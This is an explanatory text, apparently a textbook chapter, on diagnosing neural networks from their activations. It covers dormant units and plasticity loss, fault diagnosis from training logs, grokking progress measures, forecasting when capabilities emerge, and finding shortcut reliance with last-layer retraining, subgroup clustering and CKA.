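Many units are nearly silent without being completely dead. To find them, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a dormancy score:

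score of a unit = its mean absolute activation ÷ the average of these means across the layer

Suppose four units have mean absolute activations of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0. Dividing each by the layer average of 0.5 gives scores of 1.8, 1.2, 1.0 and 0. A unit counts as dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold, and Sokar and colleagues used thresholds from 0 to 0.1. They write that the scores sum to 1 within a layer, but under the formula they average 1, as in this example.

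Because the score is relative, it can mislead in two ways. If every activation in a layer shrinks a thousandfold, the scores don't change. If instead the first unit's mean rises from 0.9 to 100, the layer average becomes 25.3, and the scores of the second and third units drop to about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.025, both units now count as dormant, although their own activations haven't changed. Transformers contain a few activations this extreme, so logging the raw means too is worthwhile.

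Sokar and colleagues applied the score to agents that learn Atari games by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. The share of dormant units rose steadily during training. To find out why, the researchers trained image classifiers on fixed labels and on labels that they reshuffled periodically. Dormancy fell with fixed labels but jumped at each reshuffle. Reinforcement-learning agents face a similar problem because they calculate their own training targets, which keep changing. When the researchers gave agents fixed targets instead, dormancy fell.

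Removing the dormant units during training did not make the agents play any worse, so the problem wasn't visible in their game scores. It appeared when the network had to learn something new. Sokar and colleagues took an agent's network that had many dormant units and a fresh network, and trained both to imitate a better agent. The fresh network kept improving while the old one got worse. The networks also differed in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the dormant units caused the decline. Stronger evidence comes from a method called ReDo, which periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. ReDo improved the agents' scores, especially when they trained many times on each piece of experience.

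### Loss of plasticity in language models

A network that gradually gets worse at learning from new data is losing plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. Validation accuracy on the current task does not directly measure either.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for plasticity loss in transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times with fresh samples. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly the copy's error fell. They discarded the copy afterward, so Vietnamese was always new to the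 model.

Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The decline began later in larger models, and a curve fitted to the results predicts that it would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with a billion parameters. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a mix of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language cannot be the whole explanation.

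The researchers calculated dormancy scores for the feed-forward units of three models, with a threshold of 0.01. More than 95% of the units in the eighth layer of the 53-million-parameter model were dormant, as were nearly 80% of those in the tenth layer of the 106-million-parameter model. An average over the whole network would have hidden how concentrated the problem was. The dormant units had low activations compared with the rest of their layer, but not necessarily zero activations, because the models use an activation function that, unlike ReLU, does not output exactly zero for every negative input.

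The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three, but its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle, even as its learning kept getting worse. The average size of the weights did not reliably track the decline, and neither did the share of attention heads that spread their attention almost evenly or focused it on very few tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that none of these measures explains the loss of plasticity on its own.

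### Why units die

Units can die because of the inputs they receive. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied agents whose first layers keep their random starting weights, so that the inputs to the next layer can be measured and changed before training. Norton calls the key quantity the offset:

offset = distance of the average input vector from zero ÷ spread of the input vectors

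The spread is the square root of the summed variances of the inputs. If a layer has a single input that is 9.5 or 10.5 equally often, the average is 10 and the spread is 0.5, so the offset is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. A ReLU unit with a weight of −1 and no bias gets a negative sum for both values, so it is dead from the start. Subtracting the average changes the inputs to −0.5 and 0.5, and the same unit is then active half the time.

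The Atari game Pong has a large offset because most of the screen is a bright background that barely changes. Norton trained six agents on normal screens and six on centred screens, which had the average screen subtracted. The first trained layer had 3 to 6 live units out of 64 in the agents with normal screens, and 59 to 63 in those with centred screens. None of the agents with normal screens reached a score of 18 in 50 million steps, while all six with centred screens reached it within 5 million. A larger offset also left fewer live units in image classifiers, a recurrent network and sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions). But in the agents and classifiers, changing the offset also changed the overall magnitude of the inputs, and Norton did not separate the two effects.

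Large training steps may also kill units. A single step can change all of a unit's weights in the same direction, so a unit with thousands of inputs can shift far enough to switch off permanently. Norton considers the evidence for this weaker than the evidence for the offset.

Counts of dead units also depend on the counting rule. The figures of 59 to 63 live units include any unit that is on for at least 1% of screens. If a unit must instead have an average output above 0.01 to count as live, the same agents have only 38 to 53. Norton therefore recommends reporting the counting rule, the inputs used, the point in training and the offset along with any count.

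### Why dormancy is a poor measure of plasticity

Researchers often treat a rise in dormant units or a fall in effective rank as a sign of lost plasticity, and *FIRE* (2026) lists both as known indicators. But *SingularClip* (2026) describes dormancy as one of several mechanisms by which plasticity declines. In another, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) keeps running averages of past gradients, which can push the weights in the wrong direction when the task changes. Recordings of activations do not contain these averages.

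Some units stay active but barely learn. In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that learn to cooperate, and looked for units whose gradients were tiny compared with their weights. The share of these stagnant units changed differently over time from the share of dormant ones. Liu and colleagues also created stagnant units by altering gradients, without changing how activations were calculated. The network's error grew as they treated more units. Activations alone cannot identify stagnant units, so a log meant to track plasticity should include gradients.

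Raising the number of live units doesn't always help. Norton trained agents to play the game Breakout with the learning rate of one layer reduced to a forty-ninth of its usual value. Between 36 and 46 of the layer's units survived, compared with 9 to 26 normally, but the agents scored lower. The smaller learning rate may have slowed learning by itself, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of having more live units. In image classifiers, a larger offset reduced the median number of live units from 58 to 19 out of 64, while median accuracy rose from 0.928 to 0.964.

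Robine and colleagues found further problems when they trained image classifiers on long sequences of tasks. In one test, each task was to tell two new kinds of object apart. ReDo removed most of the silent units, but many of the remaining units then fired on 75% to 95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. Dormancy scores miss this fault because they only detect units with too little activity. In another test, which gradually added classes until there were 100, ReDo ended with more dormant units than a network with no remedy (62.3% compared with 50.0%) and lower accuracy.

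Effective rank was no more dependable. On the two-object tasks, it was higher, as hoped, for the networks with the most effective remedies (257 to 333) than for the untreated network (92). But on the 100-class test, it did not separate good methods from bad ones. *PRIME* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning case in which a method with 40% to 45% dormant units had the higher effective rank. The paper attributes this to noise in the nearly silent units, which can be wrongly counted as extra directions in the calculation. In the same experiments, the reward for a variant of the proposed method dropped abruptly while its dormancy stayed low.

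Robine and colleagues prefer to plot the firing rates of all units, layer by layer, and these plots were informative in both tests. Forcing every unit towards a rate of 50% usually raised accuracy. But the best network on the two-object tasks had rates ranging from 0% to 100%, so even on this measure, no single value indicates a good network.

### Do richer logs diagnose faults in unseen programs?

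If each statistic points to a fault, a classifier should be able to learn to diagnose faults from a log. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) tested this on 59 training programs that developers had posted on Stack Overflow. Jahan first repaired the programs, then introduced faults with 27 kinds of code change, such as removing a ReLU or setting a bad learning rate. This produced 9,845 faulty training runs and 4,382 correct ones.

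Each run's log records 26 features per epoch, as well as loss (the error that training minimises) and accuracy. Only four describe activations: measures of dying ReLU units and saturation, the mean, and the standard deviation. The others cover gradients, weights, trends in loss and accuracy, the learning rate and the computer's resources. Jahan trained classifiers on some of the programs and tested them on the rest.

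The best classifier was weak at telling faulty runs from correct ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faults found, was 0.825. But about 69% of the runs were faulty, so a detector that labels every run faulty would score 0.818. A fairer measure here is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for that detector and 1 for a perfect one. The classifier reached 0.227 when it used summaries of the whole run and 0.150 when it used only the last epoch, so the history of a run helped.

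Identifying the type of fault was also difficult. The average F1 over seven types was 0.381, compared with 0.141 for random guessing. Faults in the weights were easiest to identify, with an F1 of 0.700. Faults in the activation function had an F1 of 0.000, although activation statistics might seem best suited to catching them, and the classifier often mistook them for optimiser faults. These results are for all the features together, so they don't show how much the four activation measures contributed.

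Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, looked more closely at how well fault diagnosis carries over to new programs. The study split 5,542 runs of 38 programs in two ways. In the first, runs of the same program could appear in both the training and test data. In the second, every test program was new to the classifier. Accuracy, averaged over four types of fault, was 0.469 with the first split and 0.279 with the second. Guessing would give 0.25.

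The classifier had largely learned to recognise programs. From the first five epochs of a log, a similar classifier could identify the program 62% of the time, compared with less than 3% for guessing. If a program appears mostly with one kind of fault, a classifier can guess the fault by recognising the program. This is the same kind of shortcut as using a metal marker to detect pneumonia.

Jahan then tested whether extra logging helps detect a large gap between training and validation accuracy. The basic features included loss and accuracy. The extra logging added the mean and standard deviation of each layer's activations, along with gradients, the learning rate and resource use.

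| Features | AUROC, familiar programs | AUROC, unseen programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 0.899 | 0.826 |
| Basic and additional | 0.971 | 0.782 |

The extra features helped on familiar programs but not on unseen ones. With so few programs, the margins of error are wide, and the drop from 0.826 to 0.782 could be chance. But a second analysis, with more programs, suggests that the activation statistics hurt performance on unseen programs. Removing them raised the AUROC there from 0.627 to 0.696, more than removing any other group of extra features did. Using only loss and accuracy gave 0.812.

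Some extra measurements did transfer. Adding the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change, raised the AUROC for detecting runs that blow up from 0.918 to 0.977 on unseen programs. However, curvature is not an activation statistic.

A mean activation of 3 may be normal in one program and a sign of a fault in another. A fixed alarm threshold taken from other programs is therefore likely to fail, and it makes more sense to compare a run with healthy runs of the same program.

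### Comparing activations with a reference run

Software that runs a finished language model is especially well suited to comparison, because a second implementation of the same model often exists. Fast serving engines such as vLLM rewrite much of a model's code, and a mistake can make the model's answers worse without causing a crash. One such error in vLLM cut Gemma 3's accuracy by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Some of Gemma's layers should attend only to a window of recent tokens, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause.

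*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) automates this kind of search. The system runs the same prompts through the faulty engine and a trusted version, usually the one in Hugging Face Transformers, and records the output of every module with forward hooks. A language model matches the corresponding modules and writes code to convert their outputs to the same format. The system then compares each pair of outputs.

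Small differences are normal, because both versions round numbers to save memory. Ekka therefore also runs the trusted version at full precision and calculates

error ratio = (distance of the faulty engine's output from the full-precision output) ÷ (distance of the trusted version's rounded output from the full-precision output).

If rounding alone moves the trusted output by 0.02 and the engine's output is off by 0.021, the ratio is 1.05 and the module is probably fine. If the engine's output is off by 0.5, the ratio is 25. An error spreads to later modules, so Ekka looks for the first module after which the ratio stays above 1.5. In tests, 99% of correct modules had ratios below about 1.4, while faulty modules had ratios from 3.1 to 1,094.

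Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real errors from vLLM and another engine, SGLang. Ekka could name three suspects per attempt, and these included the faulty component in 80% of single attempts, 28 percentage points more than the better of two general coding agents. With five attempts per error, it succeeded in 88% of cases. It also traced four unsolved errors, and the engines' developers confirmed all four. A diagnosis costs about $30. The method requires a correct reference and an error that appears every time, so it is less suited to hardware faults or errors that depend on how requests overlap.

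## Can activations show learning before accuracy moves?

Activations can sometimes show learning before accuracy moves. The clearest case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later starts to answer new examples correctly. In between, test accuracy barely moves even though the network's internal calculations are changing.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changes during this plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. Their networks grokked only with weight decay, which shrinks all the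 weights slightly at every step, or another technique that discourages memorising.

### How the network adds

The network adds numbers by turning them into angles, as on a clock face. To add 6 hours to 8 o'clock, start with the hand at 8 × 30° = 240° and turn it another 180°. The total of 420° is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this with 113 positions in four steps:

1. The input weights turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.
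2. The attention and feed-forward steps combine the two inputs with the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. The network does all this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

A single frequency would work badly. With k = 1, an answer that is one too high would score 0.998, barely less than the correct answer's score of 1. With the five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

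The researchers got their first clue to this method when they plotted a unit's activation for every pair of inputs and saw regular waves. They then used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. For 433 of the 512 feed-forward units, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the activation. The weights from these units to the output consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers combined the recorded activations according to these patterns, the results closely matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)).

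Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses what they had found. Removing the ten corresponding directions from the activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Removing everything else halved the loss.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the five frequencies, the researchers could go back through training and look for them. They used two measures, both of which split the network's output scores into waves:

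- **Restricted loss** keeps only the waves at the five frequencies and measures the error of the resulting answers. It falls as the circular method starts to work.
- **Excluded loss** removes those waves and measures the error on the training pairs. Memorised answers survive the removal fairly well, so this loss rises as the network comes to depend on the circular method.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
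| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was learning a general method while its test results showed no sign of it. Weight decay favours this circular method because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Weight decay eventually removes the memorised solution, and test accuracy jumps only during that removal.

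Both measures start from the output scores, so they don't use hidden activations directly. But researchers had to analyse the network's interior first to know which waves to keep.

Networks make the same kind of hidden progress on a simpler task. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to find the parity of a few bits in a long string, for example whether an even or odd number of three particular bits are set. A guess at which bits matter does no better than chance unless it is exactly right. A random search would sometimes succeed unusually early, but none of a million short runs did. According to the paper's theory, under certain conditions the relevant bits have slightly larger gradients from the start, and training gradually amplifies the difference. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training.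 It grew steadily while loss and error were flat, and it followed a different pattern when the network trained on noise. This measure is computed from the weights, so activation recordings would not contain it.

### Expert routes in a language model

Language models see most of their training text only about once, and they are meant to do much more than one kind of arithmetic. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. A router in each layer sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts, and the router's choices are easy to record.

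The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and ran benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised enough related text, and the delay was longer for mathematics and code.

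They then followed the routes of memorised texts with two measures. For path distance, they list the experts that carry most of a text's routing weight in each layer, then count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's list into another's. Changing "3,1" in one layer to "3,5" takes one substitution. Path consistency measures how similar the chosen experts are from one layer to the next, using the router's weights to represent each expert. (The printed formula gives lower values to smoother routes, but the reported results treat higher values as smoother.)

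After memorisation, the routes of texts from the same subject became more alike, although the loss had stopped falling. The routes converged most in the early layers but diverged in the last layer. The table gives the correlation of each measure with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints, where 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
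| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Path consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. They leave out the checkpoints before accuracy began its sustained rise, so they cannot show that routes change first. Several of the rank correlations are 0.9487, the value that four checkpoints with one tie would give, so some results probably rest on very few points. Any quantity that drifts steadily in one direction will also correlate strongly with accuracy while accuracy is rising.

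Li and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Distances between mathematics and code texts showed no steady decline, so routes were not becoming more alike everywhere. How evenly the model used its experts explained only about 6% of the variation in path distance. A second model, with 55 million parameters, also showed strong correlations. But the researchers never changed the routing to test whether generalisation would change too, so the routes may only accompany whatever improves the model.

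The method calculates the two measures without a test set, which would save a lot of money during a long training run. As described, though, it identifies memorised texts by comparing their loss with the final checkpoint, so anyone monitoring a run in progress would need a different rule.

### What one logged number can reveal

Some questions may need even less data. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, start from a single number recorded at every step. They combine readings taken at fixed intervals into delay vectors. If the log repeats 0, 1, 0, −1, a reading of 0 doesn't show whether the value is about to rise or fall, but the pairs (0, 1) and (0, −1) do. For a smooth oscillation, such pairs trace a closed loop. Under certain conditions, delay vectors from one number can reconstruct the motion of the whole system that produced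 it.

The dimension of the shape they trace indicates how complex that motion is. On a curve, doubling the distance from a point takes in about twice as many neighbours; on a surface, it takes in four times as many. Apart from a small correction, the estimate is

dimension ≈ 1 ÷ average of ln(r_k / r_j),

where r_j is the distance from a delay vector to its jth nearest neighbour and r_k is the distance to the furthest neighbour considered, usually the 20th. The average covers all the nearer neighbours of all the delay vectors.

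Only some of the results use activations:

| Logged number | Experiment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit's activation | A recurrent network learns to trace a figure eight | The estimate falls from 3.6–5.1 to about 1.1; a repeating loop has dimension 1 |
| One unit's activation | Choosing a method to forecast the unit's later activations | About as good as choosing by validation error |
| Weight norm (the overall size of the weights) | Freezing all but the last layer of ResNet-18 | An alarm rule fitted on a smaller network catches all six cases, but misses pruning and cuts to the learning rate |
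| Weight norm | Grokking in small transformers | The estimate peaks during the rise in accuracy in only 2 of 6 comparable runs |
| Loss | A text autoencoder, which compresses sentences and rebuilds them | The estimate is lower when the model relies less on the compressed version |
| Loss | Sudden loss spikes in transformers learning modular addition | Warnings before 22 of 23 spikes |
| Gradient norm | Choosing among image encoders | On average 0.41 percentage points less accurate than the best choice |

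The figure-eight result is the best evidence that one unit can reflect the state of a whole network. The full hidden state also repeated almost exactly after training, as the estimate suggested. But the estimate isn't always accurate. It averaged 6.4 for networks producing three independent tones and 5.6 for those producing four.

For loss spikes, a simpler statistic did slightly better than the dimension estimate. Karlov and Kravatskiy calculated the log's roughness, which is the standard deviation of its step-to-step changes divided by the standard deviation of the log itself. With thresholds chosen on earlier runs, roughness gave advance warning of all 23 spikes and the dimension estimate of 22. Both raised 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. An alarm based on only the lowest recent loss also caught all 23, with slightly fewer false alarms, so there is little reason to use delay vectors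 for this task.

The weight-norm estimate gave no usable warning of grokking. When the researchers looked back from the moment of generalisation, 24 of 26 settings of the method showed a deeper dip in every grokking run than in the controls. After they removed the linear trend from the logs, none of the 26 did.

### Were the measures designed with hindsight?

Restricted loss depends on five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified in the finished network, so they could not have calculated it during the original run. They also acknowledge that they cannot predict when grokking will happen. Barez and colleagues say that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

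Another network may also use a different mechanism. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks much like Nanda's often learn a different method of modular addition, and sometimes run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. A measure based on that algorithm might work better across networks.

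The objection applies less to Barak's weight measure, which followed from theory. Explanations of grokking have also led to successful predictions. According to Barez and colleagues, Vikrant Varma and others explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. Varma's group used this explanation to predict, and then observed, networks that go back to memorising and networks that generalise only partly.

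Forecasting when a particular run will improve is a harder test, because the rule must be set before the run starts. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tried a fixed alarm rule on 17 runs with fresh random seeds, 5 of which grokked. Their score, which uses the probabilities the model gives to correct answers, separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of about 0.93. The alarm caught four of the five grokking runs, but it also went off in half of the other 12. On another set of runs, it caught nothing. A version that used hidden activations raised no alarms at all, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their method being designed for single numbers.

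*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) provides the most convincing test of advance warning. It studies induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the model learns to follow a new "A" with "B". Before this skill appears, an attention head usually starts to focus on the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds and recorded this head's attention to the previous token. This attention crossed a threshold a median of 975 steps before the skill emerged, about 15% of the training time. A threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

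Howe then committed to the rule, predicting that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and trained new models to test it. The prediction was right for all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and for 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The alarm never went off in six runs where the model could not learn the skill.

Howe also tried to make the rule fail, and it did in a language where looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons. There, the alarm went off in all 10 runs in which induction could not develop. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's output. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between alarm and skill, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, predicting that the skill would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the training step at which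 the alarm went off. The prediction held in all five runs at a new learning rate.

This kind of forecast only works if someone already knows which internal change comes before the skill. Earlier research had identified that change for induction, but most abilities that developers worry about have no known precursor. Howe also needed many small training runs to set the interval and measure false alarms, whereas a leading laboratory may train its largest model only once.

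## Can activations tell apart two models with the same accuracy?

The random seed of a training run sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Runs that differ only in the seed usually reach almost the same validation accuracy, but they can behave very differently on unfamiliar data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to underspecification, which means that a training procedure can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, and chance determines which one a run produces.

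They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. The table gives the mean accuracy on several kinds of test image, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
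| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet, familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. This suggests that the training data had not pushed every copy towards the same bad cue, because they should then have all failed in the same way. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test set.

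D'Amour and colleagues needed new kinds of labelled images to find these differences. Activations can help explain why a network fails on such images, and they sometimes point to an unlabelled group on which it fails.

### A shortcut that the average hides

Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying shortcuts, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. There are 3,498 images of landbirds on land and 1,057 of waterbirds on water, but only 184 of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land.

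Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on these images in the usual way. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, was 74.9%. The worst group barely lowers the average because mismatched images make up only 5% of the total.

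The worst-group score shows that the network depends on the background, but not whether it failed to learn what the birds look like or learned it and gave it too little weight. To find out, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without any mismatched birds, which scored only 38.4% on its worst group, reached 94% on the grey images, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey images.

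They then repaired the network without changing how it processes images:

1. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last.
2. Record the activations that used to feed it, for a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups.
3. Fit a new last layer to these recordings by logistic regression, the same method as for a linear probe.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Unlike a probe, the new layer becomes part of the network and changes its outputs. The same repair works on network B, the X-ray classifier that relies on the metal marker. Its third unit, h3, encodes the lung's cloudiness, so changing the last layer to "output = h3 − 0.5" makes the network classify all five scans correctly.

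An engineer can use this diagnosis to decide what to fix. A network that lacks the right features needs new training, and perhaps new data, but one that has them and weights them badly may need only a new last layer, which takes minutes to fit. The repair lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, so anyone choosing between the two networks on that score would have kept the one that depends on the background.

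The repair works less well when a shortcut has kept the network from learning the harder feature properly. The Waterbirds network may have learned much about birds from its earlier training on ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and got every image in their worst group wrong. A new classifier trained on the recorded activations could still identify the bottom picture accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it was less accurate with cars and trucks.

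Gains also varied between tasks. In a dataset of faces where few blond people are men, worst-group accuracy for hair colour rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. In a language task where words like "no" and "never" predict many of the answers, it rose only from 65.9% to 74.7%. Someone must also identify the shortcut before using the method, because the balanced set requires group labels.

### Finding failing subgroups without labels

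Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, use activations to search for groups that nobody has labelled. Their method, George, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the ordinary labels, for example "waterbird" and "landbird".
2. Record the activations just before the last layer for every image.
3. Compress each vector to a few dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
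4. Take one class at a time and sort its vectors into clusters. An automatic rule chooses the number of clusters, favouring points that are close to their own cluster and far from the others. Standard algorithms such as k-means often missed small clusters, so George also tries finer splits and discards those that look spurious.
5. Calculate the accuracy for each cluster on held-out images. If the worst cluster is far below the overall accuracy, the class probably contains a subgroup that the network handles badly.

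Such subgroups should show up in the activations because the last layer applies the same calculation to every vector. If two subgroups of a class had identical distributions of activations, the network would be equally accurate on both. An accuracy gap therefore implies some difference in the activations, and a larger gap makes the subgroups easier to separate.

Sohoni and colleagues tested George on data where they knew the subgroups but hid them from the method. The scores below are accuracies, except for the skin lesions, where they are AUROCs.

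| Task | Overall | Worst cluster | Worst known subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Blond or not blond | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Digits below 5, or 5 and above, with few 8s | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Benign or malignant skin lesions | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.875 |

In each case, performance on the worst cluster was a much better warning than the overall score. The skin lesions are the most useful example because they come from real medical images. About half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. The clusters separated images with patches from those without. In 70% of runs, they also split the images without patches, producing a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had required a biopsy, compared with below 7% in the other clusters. The network did worst on these biopsied lesions, which were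 also harder for doctors to judge.

The clusters can be very impure, though. For waterbirds on land, the best-matching cluster contained 91% of the subgroup, but only 19% of the images in the cluster belonged to it. The other images are easier and raise the cluster's accuracy, so the worst cluster scored 13.5 points higher than the worst subgroup. For blond men, only 14% of the cluster belonged to the subgroup. Clusters also don't always correspond to failures. In 60% of runs on the digits, George split the 7s into two styles of handwriting. Someone still has to look at the images in a cluster to work out what they have in common.

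Sohoni and colleagues also used the clusters to train a second network, which minimised the error on whichever cluster was doing worst. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%. On the hair-colour task, it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, far below the 89.3% that the same training achieved with the true subgroup labels. Clustering the activations of BiT instead raised it to 87.3%, but on the other datasets BiT's activations gave worse results than those of the network under study. Training on clusters brought no real improvement for skin lesions, even though the clusters had revealed the problem. (Clustering within a class can also help to find deliberately poisoned training data, which is a different use of the same idea.)

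### Comparing two networks with CKA

Two networks can hold the same information in different units or spread it over several, so comparing them unit by unit doesn't work. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) instead compares relations between inputs, such as whether two images that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other.

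Their measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Record both networks on the same inputs and arrange each recording as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Subtract each column's mean, and call the resulting tables X and Y. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

For each pair of units, one from each network, YᵀX contains the sum of the products of their activations across all inputs. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the relations between inputs are the same in both networks, apart from overall scale.

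Suppose two networks have two units each, and four inputs give these centred activations:

| Input | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The dot product of the two networks' first units is 3 + 3 = 6, that of their second units is 1 + 1 = 2, and those of the mixed pairs are 0, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 36 + 4 = 40. The nonzero entries of XᵀX are 2 and 2, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √8 ≈ 2.83. Those of YᵀY are 18 and 2, so ‖YᵀY‖ = √328 ≈ 18.11. CKA is therefore 40 ÷ (2.83 × 18.11) ≈ 0.78.

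Rotating all the vectors of one network leaves CKA unchanged. If we turn every vector in X by 45 degrees, (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and each unit's activation becomes a mixture of the two old activations. The distances between inputs stay the same, so the CKA between X and its rotated version is 1. Renumbering the units or multiplying all activations by the same factor has no effect either.

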